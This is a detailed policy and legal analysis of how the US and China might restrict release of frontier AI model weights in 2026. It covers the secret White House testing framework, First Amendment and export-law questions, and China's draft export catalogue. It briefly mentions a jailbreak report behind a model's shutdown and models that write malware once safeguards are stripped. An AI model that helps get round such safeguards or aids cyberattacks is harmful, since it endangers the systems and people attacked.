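The administration finished the testing framework at the beginning of August and did not publish it. A White House official told reporters that just because documents were unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials presented the framework to executives from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

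Most public information about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those abilities or risks. It excludes open models and expressly does not restrict them after release. Mitchell reported that officials had been considering extending it to open-weight models, but by early December there was no public sign of an extension.

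Because the framework excludes open-weight models, the government most closely reviews the models that are easiest to withdraw. Testing before release matters more for open models because they can't be withdrawn, whereas a dangerous closed model can be shut off the same day, as Fable 5 was. MacCarthy thinks the exclusion went too far and attributes it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. The campaign opposed a ban on Chinese models, but the exclusion also freed American open models from review. In early October, Reflection AI published its first model, Beam, an open-weight model that would fall outside the framework Axios described.

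There were practical reasons to leave Chinese developers out of a system built on cooperation. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist saying the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (Qwen is Alibaba's family of open models). MacCarthy disagrees and would require any model sold or distributed in the United States, foreign or domestic, to pass American safety tests. That would give Washington something to bargain with in its safety talks with China. The requirement would need a statute, and Hugging Face and the cloud companies would have to enforce it.

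Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, then sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to many government records. It received 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Around the start of November the White House refused to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework's text was still not public in early December. A company planning a release can ask officials whether its model is covered, but outsiders cannot check whether officials treat companies alike.

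The threats against Chinese open models had also produced little. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the administration had put none of the laboratories on the Entity List over distillation. David Sacks, who influences Trump's technology policy, suggested that companies' own defences made government action less urgent. Anthropic said its new defences had cut by 90 to 99 percent the amount of its models' reasoning that others could extract.

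Congress was working on narrower limits. A House bill of 1 October, the China FIREWALL Act, would forbid federal agencies to use Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Pentagon, naming ten companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and covering models derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. A start-up that wanted military contracts would have to avoid Chinese weights, and Zhou expects other firms in regulated industries to grow cautious too. Both bills govern what the government buys, and neither would stop an American company from publishing weights or an American citizen from downloading Chinese ones. By early December there was no public sign of a federal rule on either.

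### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner argues in a Center for American Progress article that the administration has built a licensing system for closed models without admitting it. He says that no single step amounts to licensing, but that the steps do in combination. Officials set the standard in secret, help decide who gets early access, and tell companies when they may launch, and the threat of another letter keeps companies cooperating. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published by the AI policy news site Transformer, calls the result "the worst version" of licensing because officials acted after release, on one report of a jailbreak, with no agreed threshold.

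The administration's June order calls the framework voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing. Conner calls the Anthropic directive a "stark contradiction" of that promise. The contradiction is less clear in the order's text, because the licensing disclaimer limits only what its own section authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export control. The administration is formally right that no rule obliges a developer to submit a model.

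In practice a company such as OpenAI has little choice, and it gets fewer protections than a real licence applicant would. There are no published criteria, no binding deadline for officials and no clear route of appeal. The Ninth Circuit found roughly the same faults in the encryption rules in 1999. Conner is a political opponent of the administration, and some of the abuses the article describes, such as early access for one party before an election, are hypothetical. But the article concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

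Open questions in October still included which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. Conner wants Congress to give the executive a clear but temporary power to restrict dangerous models, including open-weight ones, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic also said on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute. Members of Congress have introduced two bills that begin to address this, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

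## Whether American law lets the government forbid publication of weights

The directive to Anthropic in June 2026 cut off customers of hosted models. An order forbidding a company to publish weights would raise different questions, and no American court has ruled on one. Officials would need authority from Congress, and the order would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. Judges usually consider authority first, because if officials lacked it, the court could cancel the order without deciding whether weights are speech.

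### Export law

The law most likely to let the government forbid publication of weights is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers technology as well as goods. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that weights fit export law most clearly, because they are the technology itself.

The main obstacle is the published-information exclusion, a Commerce Department regulation that the department can narrow, as it did for encryption software in 1996. In 2020 the department also withheld the exclusion from files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can turn directly into the frame of a gun. The gun rule is the closer model for weights because it covers files that a machine can use but not written explanations.

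If the department sent a company a letter without first changing the regulation, the company could accuse the department of ignoring its own rules. Officials would reply that the exclusion protects only technology that is already public, and that the weights were still private when the letter arrived. No court has decided this question.

Officials could change the regulation quickly, because the act exempts export rules from the public comment that most federal rules require. The act also rules out the usual court challenge to an agency's decision, although a company could still sue on constitutional grounds or argue that officials had exceeded the act. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would publish weights first and contest the rule afterwards.

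Export law restricts transfers to foreigners, so a company could still lawfully give its weights to any American whose citizenship it had checked. Any of those people could then leak the file.

### Emergency powers, defence production and nuclear secrets

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. This power is poorly suited to stopping an open release, because foreigners usually have no interest in an unreleased model that an American company owns. The act's Berman Amendment also bars presidents from using it to restrict "information or informational materials", apart from some items already under export control.

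In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on the Berman Amendment when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. They were protecting the videos people shared, so their rulings do not settle whether weights count as informational materials. Legion LegalTech argued in its suit over the Anthropic directive that Fable 5 and its answers do count, as Harvard Law Review notes, but the directive was withdrawn before a court decided the question.

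The Supreme Court has since read IEEPA narrowly in a tariff case. In February 2026, it held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the president's power under the act to "regulate" imports does not include imposing tariffs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026).

The Defense Production Act, on which Biden based the 2023 reporting rule, has more support among lawyers. Bullock et al. (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, rank it among the most promising existing powers, along with export rules and IEEPA, and think it might support licensing. It looks less promising as a basis for banning publication. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a paper by two researchers at AI safety organisations, the act lets a president put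 government orders ahead of private ones, forbid the hoarding of scarce materials and demand information from companies. These powers exist to secure supplies for defence, and weights are hardly scarce when anyone with the file can copy it. The government could probably use the act to make a company report a model, but not to make it withhold one.

The Atomic Energy Act comes closest to allowing a ban on publishing weights. Most American secrecy rules cover only information that the government owns or controls, but this act makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. Lawyers call this information "born secret". Officials could perhaps use the act against a model that gave out workable bomb designs, on the theory that its weights contain them. The act does not cover hacking or biology.

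### Whether Congress would have to act

Courts have become less willing to let agencies use old statutes to claim new powers. In *What Makes a Question “Major”?*, Lim (2026) defines the major questions doctrine as requiring clear authorization from Congress when the executive claims a power of vast economic and political significance. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency can license the release of AI models until Congress passes a law. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) also argues that the Court's rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open weights.

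Their conclusion is convincing for a licensing system covering the whole industry. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the obvious body to run the tests, has no authority to restrict models, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out. A temporary export order on one model is a much smaller use of power, and Congress expressly put the Commerce Department in charge of technology exports. The dissenters in the tariff case also thought that the major questions doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs, according to *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*. But a judge might doubt that an order is about foreign affairs if its main effect is to stop an American company from publishing to Americans.

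State legislatures have general power to protect public safety, so they do not need authority from a federal statute. If California had enacted SB 1047, which would have banned dangerous releases, the legal dispute would probably have been mostly about free speech.

### The case that weights are a tool

The rulings for Bernstein and Junger protected source code as a way to exchange ideas, but neither extended that protection to object code, which only machines read. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are like object code. Even a skilled engineer learns nothing from looking at a model's billions of numbers without running the model or analysing it by computer.

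A defender of open weights might answer that publishing them is still the best way to tell other researchers about the model. Rozenshtein replies, borrowing from the law professor Orin Kerr, that handing over a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but this doesn't make the padlock speech. If it did, almost any object or act would be speech about itself.

In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add that no human writes the weights either, because a training procedure produces them. They accept that the First Amendment would stop a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government, but they think it allows a law that restricts weights because of what the model can do, such as help somebody make a biological weapon. Salib compares AI systems with loudspeakers, which get some protection because people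 use them to speak, but less than speech itself gets.

Rozenshtein also concedes that people may have a right to use a model, much as they have a right to play a video game even though its object code is not speech, but argues that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. This argument works for ChatGPT's customers, but less well for the hospitals and researchers who need the weights themselves.

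### The case that weights are speech

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that both camps confuse an AI system's algorithms, which are instructions that courts let governments regulate fairly freely, with its weights, which are data. A language model's weights represent an enormous collection of writing that people chose, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that selecting and arranging other people's speech is itself expression, even when software does it on a huge scale. Paradis sees no principled reason to treat a developer's choice of training data differently.

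Paradis also rejects the objection that weights are unprotected because people cannot read them. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either, yet the music on it is protected speech. Paradis admits that a language model transforms its material far more than a disc does and doesn't reproduce it faithfully, but finds nothing in existing law that makes this difference matter. The argument covers only language models. Paradis assumes that a model of protein folding would get the weaker protection given to scientific data.

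The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, applied its old slogan that "code is speech" to the Anthropic directive in June 2026, but accepted that real cyber risks might justify limited rules. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) puts more weight on the public's right to receive information.

The compact disc comparison answers the objection that weights are unreadable numbers, but it doesn't show that a ban would target anything the developer expressed. China's political filing tests would be plainly unconstitutional in the United States, for reasons Paradis explains. An order based on a model's ability to break into hospital computers is different, because officials would object to that ability whatever the developer had chosen to say. The tool view therefore seems stronger for most safety orders. A ban on models that explain how to grow a virus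 is a harder case, because the danger lies in the text itself.

No court has decided whether weights are speech, and the Supreme Court has never squarely ruled on software. The answer would determine how much the government has to prove:

| How a court might see the ban | What the government must show | Likely result if it has good evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are not speech | a rational reason | the ban survives |
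| It limits a tool, with a side effect on speech ("intermediate scrutiny") | a substantial interest, with no more burden on speech than necessary | the ban probably survives |
| It limits speech because of its content ("strict scrutiny") | a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule | uncertain |
| It forbids speech before publication | direct, immediate and irreparable harm | the ban probably fails |

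Courts have mostly applied intermediate scrutiny to software. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did.

Mark and Scher think a ban could also pass strict scrutiny. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. But the Court stressed that the law covered only help coordinated with those groups and left people free to speak independently. A company that posts weights for everyone is not coordinating with such a group, so the case supports a ban less than Mark and Scher suggest.

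### The hydrogen bomb article

If weights are speech, a ban on releasing them is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unlawful. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country before a court could forbid it.

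Eight years later a judge did forbid a publication. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. He had no security clearance and drew on interviews, factory visits and published material. After seeing a draft, the Energy Department said the article contained born-secret data, and the government went to court in March 1979.

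Judge Robert Warren did not think the article would let an amateur build a bomb, but he feared it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He saw two main differences from the Pentagon Papers case. The Pentagon Papers were historical, while the article contained technical information that the public did not need to debate nuclear policy. The government could also rely on a statute this time. The Atomic Energy Act forbids people to disclose such data when they have reason to believe it will harm the United States, and lets judges issue orders to prevent disclosure. Warren banned publication while the case continued.

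The ban lasted about six months. In September another Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter from a different amateur that explained much of the same design. The government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled, and *The Progressive* published the article. *United States v. The Progressive* shows that a judge may stop a technical publication when the danger is grave and Congress has passed a specific law. It doesn't bind other courts, and Mark and Scher call it the only case to address born secrecy directly.

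Officials defending a ban on publishing weights would be in a weaker position than the government was in 1979. Nobody then doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do, while the harm from a model depends on strangers choosing to misuse it. The officials would also have no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. On the other hand, a model file does the work for its user, so it is more dangerous than an article that a country needs scientists and factories to use.

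### What Freedman requires of a licence

A licensing system is a different kind of prior restraint because it requires people to ask permission, which the government may grant. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to state censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it. The state convicted him, although it admitted the censors would have approved the film.

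The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the system gave too little protection against a wrong decision. The censor must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time. In court, the censor must prove that the state may ban the film. Any restraint before the judge rules must be brief, and the judge must rule promptly. Other cases require clear written standards, so that officials cannot refuse whatever they dislike.

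Courts don't require these safeguards when a permit doesn't depend on what people say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court let a city require permits for large gatherings in parks without *Freedman*'s deadlines and court proceedings, though it still needed adequate standards to guide officials. Whether a licence for weights is more like a film censor's approval or a park permit depends on the unresolved dispute over whether weights are speech.

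### An order not to publish model X for 90 days

Suppose the Commerce Department learns that the Californian company in the earlier example is about to publish its model, which greatly helps amateurs break into hospital computers. It orders the company not to publish the model for 90 days.

The order's legal basis would be plausible if the department had already removed weights like these from the published-information exclusion, and doubtful otherwise. If the judge saw the weights as a tool, the company's own test results would probably justify a short delay. If the judge saw them as speech, the order would almost certainly fail, however good the evidence, because it cites no published standard, was issued without a judge's approval, and leaves the company to challenge it in court.

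Ninety days is also long by Freedman's measure. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court saved a law on seizing obscene imports by giving officials 14 days to go to court and the court 60 days to decide. A similar schedule for model X would take

14 + 60 = 74 days

which fits inside the 90 with 16 to spare. The government could therefore get most of the delay it wanted if it went to court itself within two weeks and proved its case there.

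*Governing AI R&D* would handle model X through "approval regulation". Congress would authorise an agency to approve models before training and release, as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, and the agency would publish its criteria in advance. The 90-day order would then be one step in a known procedure. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept this even if weights are speech, provided the system has Freedman's safeguards. They think weights probably are not speech, but the algorithms used to train them probably are.

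Drug companies have to prove that their products are safe, and Mark and Scher want AI companies to make a similar case, but one of the safeguards they list puts the burden of justifying a refusal on the government. If weights are speech, the agency could require a company to hand over test results but could not refuse a release merely because the company had failed to prove it safe. The agency would then lack much of what makes drug approval strict.

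Rulemaking is also slow. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for the White House to review a proposed rule, 30 to 180 days for public comment and up to 90 more for a final review. The total can reach 210 to 360 days, not counting drafting, so an agency that started writing its rule when it heard about model X would be far too late. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from the White House review. A revised version of the paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, adds that the government must define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, since the constitutional right to a fair procedure depends on having such an interest.

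Vagle (2026), in the October Lawfare article *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. For model X, that would plausibly mean a written threshold for dangerous cyber abilities, an early hearing and a requirement that officials prove their case. The order could then survive whether or not the judge decided that weights are speech.

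This is the safer design, and it would burden officials only modestly if they have real evidence. They would have to show a judge their cyber tests, some of them classified, within weeks. Judge Warren examined secret evidence in private in 1979, so this is possible, but the verbal explanations the administration gave one company in 2026 would not be enough. Even with these procedural safeguards, officials could not forbid publication unless Congress had granted them that power.

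An order issued to punish a company for speaking out would be unlawful even if officials followed fair procedure. In the separate dispute over Anthropic's Pentagon contract, a court temporarily blocked the government's sanctions, which EFF and others had called retaliation for the company's public stand. A company could raise the same objection to a ban on its weights even if weights are not speech.

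Model X's developer might not need to win any of these arguments. If a laboratory in another country published a comparable model on the fortieth day, the government would struggle to justify the remaining fifty days. It faced the same difficulty when the *Press Connection* printed its letter.

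## China's export controls on model weights, 2020 to 2026

In 2026 the foreign laboratory most likely to undercut an American ban in this way was Chinese. China's filing rules for chatbots apply to services for the public inside the country. The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology run a separate system for technology that leaves the country, and in October 2026 they proposed extending it to the largest AI models.

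### The catalogue

The system is based on the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export, which the ministries have revised several times since 2001. Georgetown's CSET counts it as one of China's three major export control lists. The other two cover dual-use items. The catalogue bans the export of technologies in its prohibited part and requires a licence to export those in its much longer restricted part.

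The December 2023 catalogue allows officials to ban an export to protect national security, the public interest, public morals, health or the environment, or to comply with a treaty.

The licence for a restricted technology comes in two stages, under regulations from 2001. The company first asks for permission to negotiate, and officials have 30 working days to decide. If they agree, the company may hold substantive talks with a foreign buyer and sign a contract, which it then submits to get the licence itself. Officials have another 15 working days for that. Their part can therefore take

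30 + 15 = 45 working days

or nine weeks, on top of the time the parties need to agree a deal. The procedure assumes that there is a buyer and a contract. A developer that posts weights online has neither, so the ministries would have to adapt the procedure before they could apply it to an open-weight release.

In December 2023 the ministries cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134 by deleting 34 and adding four, according to Han Kun. They also narrowed some entries on frontier technologies after hearing from industry. The firm thought the changes would help internet and AI companies expand abroad. The October 2026 draft, by contrast, would add 40 entries, 23 of them on AI.

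### TikTok and Manus

The catalogue became famous because of TikTok. On 14 August 2020 President Trump ordered its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business. Two weeks later the ministries revised the catalogue for the first time since 2008. They added to the restricted part a technology for pushing personalised information to users based on data analysis, which describes the software that picks the next video on TikTok. The entry named no company, but ByteDance said it would comply. A buyer now needed Beijing's permission to acquire this software, the most valuable part of the app. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the state news agency that ByteDance should consider whether to suspend the sale talks.

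ByteDance never completed a sale under that order. The dispute lasted until January 2026, when a joint venture led by American investors took over the business. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent and licensed the algorithm to the new company instead of selling it.

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. A Chinese team launched it in March 2025 and then moved the company's headquarters to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy the company that December, reportedly for more than $2 billion. In April 2026 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the companies to undo the deal. According to Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), a news digest, the agency relied on the catalogue as well as the rules on foreign investment and data exports. In the digest's account, the agency reasoned that the team had developed the core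 technology in China and had not fully separated the Singapore company from its Chinese affiliates. A digest is weak evidence of an agency's legal reasoning, but if this account is right, an AI laboratory could not escape the catalogue by moving its head office abroad and publishing from there.

Both cases concerned a deal between known companies that took months to complete. Officials had time to notice, and in the Manus case they could order the parties to reverse the deal after it was announced. An order to reverse an open-weight release would accomplish very little.

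### The talks in the summer of 2026

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Chinese officials worried about what such a model could do to Chinese computers and about which Chinese models foreigners could get. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, closed-door talks on restricting foreign access to Chinese models began in June. The Commerce Ministry led the talks, and the planning agency took part.

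The Financial Times reported in July that the ministry had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. According to a summary in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, they discussed limits on sending key training data abroad and on letting foreign users download model weights. Foreign customers would still have had hosted access. Reuters reported that the restrictions might cover both closed and open models. According to RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), officials also considered making leaks of Chinese AI technology an offence under the National Security Law and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. The talks also covered unreleased models.

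All of this came from unnamed people, who described options ranging from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Companies warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

The companies seem to have had some success. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, often explains official policy. Its article, 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), quotes two lawyers from the firm Dacheng who joined the discussions. They said that officials had kept adjusting the AI entries to match the industry's progress, and that the published text reflected many of the companies' concerns. The published text did not include the limit on foreign downloads that the newspapers had described in July.

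### Announcement No. 48

The Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2026) issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October, and the science ministry co-signed it. The announcement does two things, which much of the foreign coverage treated as one.

Proposed new entries for the catalogue have no legal force until the ministries adopt them. The public could comment on the proposal until 15 November, and by early December there was no public sign of a final version.

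The other is a duty to register, which has applied since the day of publication and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register on a ministry website before it exports any technology on the draft list. This covers exports that had started but were not complete on 16 October. The duty arises when a company

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- licenses technology from China for use abroad;
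- comes under the ownership or control of a foreign party, along with its technology;
- exports in some other way that the ministry has said needs registration.

The company states who it is, who will receive the technology and in which country, what the technology is for, and how much the export is worth. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said companies must judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list. The announcement sets no waiting period after registration and gives officials no power to refuse a registration.

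The form is poorly suited to open-weight releases, because a developer that posts a file for everyone cannot name the recipient or the country. But an open-source licence permits people abroad to use the technology, and at least two companies have treated their open releases as exports they had to register. The ministry could settle the question at any time by issuing a notice under the last item.

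### What the draft list covers

Of the 40 proposed entries, 14 would prohibit exports and 26 would require a licence. Besides AI, they cover biomedicine and solar panels. The table lists the AI entries most directly relevant to models. Its details come from the ministry's statements, the Yuyuan Tantian article and Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the draft item by item.

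| Technology | Proposed status | What brings it under the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Largest models | licence | at least 10^26 training operations, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten |
| Models trained on "important data" | licence | the data, whatever the model's size |
| Models trained on "core data" and offered as a service | ban | the data, whatever the model's size |
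| Advanced agents | licence | performance, such as splitting a task into 20 steps, running 60 agents at once or using 200 tools |
| Advanced agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | ban | the main use |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | licence | the ability to find flaws |
| AI-driven writing and mutation of malicious code | ban | the ability to make malware |

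A model falls under the first entry if it meets any of the three tests. The compute test uses the same figure as Biden's reporting order and the American state laws. The top-ten test has no equivalent in the European or American rules. A note in the draft bases the ranking on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The ranking test, unlike a fixed compute threshold, still covers models that reach the same ability with less compute. It also becomes stricter or looser as other countries' models improve. If American companies filled all ten places, it would cover no Chinese model, however dangerous. The definition does not specify which evaluations count as mainstream, or whether the ten are companies or models. The second question could decide whether a Chinese model needs a licence, because a leaderboard may list several versions from each leading laboratory.

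Timing is also a problem, because a model has no public ranking yet if its developer uploads the weights on the day it announces the model. Officials would have a ranking if the company offered hosted access first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, releasing the weights more than a week after the announcement.

The entries on data protect the state's information. China's Data Security Law defines core data as data that concern national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. Important data are a wider class that government departments list for their own fields. A model can memorise and repeat parts of its training text, so someone abroad who had the weights might extract secrets. A small model trained on hospital or military records would fall under these entries, while a much larger one trained on ordinary web pages might not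 need a licence.

The use-based entries ban the export of agent technology built mainly for sensitive state work, while the same technology otherwise needs a licence. The wording in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) literally translates as "specially or mainly used" for such work, so a general-purpose model that a ministry adopted would probably stay exportable.

### Malware and general-purpose models

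The two cyber entries come closest to the danger governments fear from open weights. The ministry's spokesperson said that AI that writes malicious code on its own could attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems, and could harm "the common security of humanity" if non-state groups obtained it.

The entries restrict much more if they cover general-purpose models. Any leading model that writes good software can also write malware once somebody has removed its safeguards. If that ability put a model under the ban, the ban would cover nearly every strong Chinese model and end open releases at the frontier. This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's statement that companies could still freely export the vast majority of AI technologies. It seems more likely that officials mean purpose-built systems, such as a tool that keeps rewriting a virus until antivirus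 programs no longer recognise it.

On that narrower reading, the ban does not cover general models that somebody downloads and fine-tunes for attacks, which is the more common route to the same harm. Finding vulnerabilities is a harder case because it is a central selling point of coding models, and the draft would only require a licence for it.

### What the draft leaves out

The draft excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source releases, academic papers or similar routes. Models whose weights companies have already released would stay outside the controls, even those above 2 trillion parameters, according to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Caixin (财新网).

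The American exclusion for published information also covers the act of publishing. Under the Chinese draft, a company's first release of a listed model would count as an export, and only later copying would be exempt. The Chinese ministries could therefore approve or block an upload in advance, a power the United States does not currently claim.

The draft also exempts hosted access, so foreigners could use even the largest models through an app, a website or a programming interface. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), from the site ChinaTechNews, distinguishes access to a service from transfer of the underlying technology. Small versions that run on a foreigner's own phone or computer are also exempt, even though their weights leave China.

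This is nearly the reverse of the American directive to Anthropic in June, which cut foreigners off from hosted models. The Chinese approach makes technical sense and suits the companies, which earn money abroad from hosted access.

A Chinese company that installs its model on servers abroad falls in between. The draft would require an ordinary licence if the servers belong to a foreign customer, and an automatic licence if they belong to the company's own cloud service.

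The spokesperson said the core question is whether a restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Some Chinese laboratories train models in data centres abroad, so a company might argue that those weights were never in China and therefore cannot leave it. The Manus decision suggests that officials would look at where people developed the technology and reject that argument.

### The automatic licence

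The ministry promises automatic licences and similar conveniences for open-sourcing AI technology. The spokesperson described this as 即报即出, which roughly means that a company can export as soon as it reports the export. The same treatment would apply to developing technology jointly with foreigners and taking part in international standards work.

Under the automatic procedure, a company that wanted to publish a model in the global top ten would apply, receive the licence almost at once and upload the file. Officials would not ask whether the model was dangerous. The company would avoid the ordinary procedure, which takes nine weeks and requires a contract. The ministry has not published the steps of the automatic procedure, and the Dacheng lawyers said that companies were still waiting for clearer practical guidance.

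The ministry grants no licences, automatic or otherwise, for banned technologies, so a developer that had trained a model on core data could not lawfully publish its weights abroad. Open release appears to be the easiest way to export technologies that only need a licence, including vulnerability discovery.

Like the American Diffusion Rule, this oddly puts less scrutiny on publishing weights, which cannot be undone, than on selling them privately. Suppose Moonshot builds a successor to Kimi K3 with 3 trillion parameters, and a Brazilian hospital chain wants to run it on its own computers. If Moonshot sells the chain a private copy, it needs an ordinary licence, which officials can refuse. If it posts the weights for everyone, it gets an automatic licence, and the hospitals and anyone else can download the model that day. The Chinese ministries would at least hear about the release beforehand.

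### Three models under the draft

Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is well over the size limit. It also ranked in the top three on several indexes when it appeared, so it would meet the ranking test too. It probably would not meet the compute test. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters on each token, and by the European Commission's formula it would have to learn from

10^26 ÷ (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14

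tokens, or 160 trillion, to reach 10^26 operations. That is almost five times the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. Because K3's weights went online in July, the draft would not affect it at all. Its successor would need a licence.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is also already public, is below both numerical limits. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, and its pre-training took about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. Whether it was in the global top ten when DeepSeek released it in April depends on how officials count. DeepSeek would easily be among the ten best developers, but V4-Pro might not have been among the ten best models, because several American companies each offered a handful.

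Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is the newest of the three. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October, six days after the announcement, that people could download it. Shen's *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (2026) reports that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was the first Chinese language model to rank among the world's top three on leading benchmarks. GLM-5.3 would therefore very probably meet the ranking test, whatever its size. RANE, a risk consultancy, describes GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, so the vulnerability entry might also cover GLM-5.3.

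If the draft had been law, Z.AI would have needed a licence for GLM-5.3 and would have got it automatically. As things stood, it only had to register if it uploaded the weights after 16 October. There is no public sign of whether it did.

Like K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 is a Chinese model over the size limit. *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, reports that it has 3.5 trillion parameters.

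### The first registrations

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open models, had completed the registration and gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing. MiniMax confirmed this for some of its models in a statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day, at most six days after the announcement. DeepSeek did not immediately answer questions from Reuters, and neither company's registration is public.

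English-language reports made this sound like an official decision on the models. In *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, Stan (2026) translated the post as saying that the companies had obtained the rights to publish and license their models, and other outlets wrote of approval. The Chinese text says only that the companies completed the formalities and then released the models. The announcement gives officials no power to refuse a registration, so completing one did not amount to approval.

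Even so, the registrations suggest that some Chinese companies now believe they must tell the government before they publish weights for foreigners. A ministry that knows of a coming release can ask for tests, or call the company's managers and suggest a delay. But a company can register a few minutes before it uploads the file, which leaves the ministry little time to act.

### Why Beijing might want these controls

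The official explanation is safety, and the ministry spoke of preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen in July that China might follow the United States in judging some models too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". Safety explains the entry on malware, but not why the draft would give an automatic licence to open releases, which nobody can recall, and an ordinary one to a private sale. The limits on size, compute and rank also would not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

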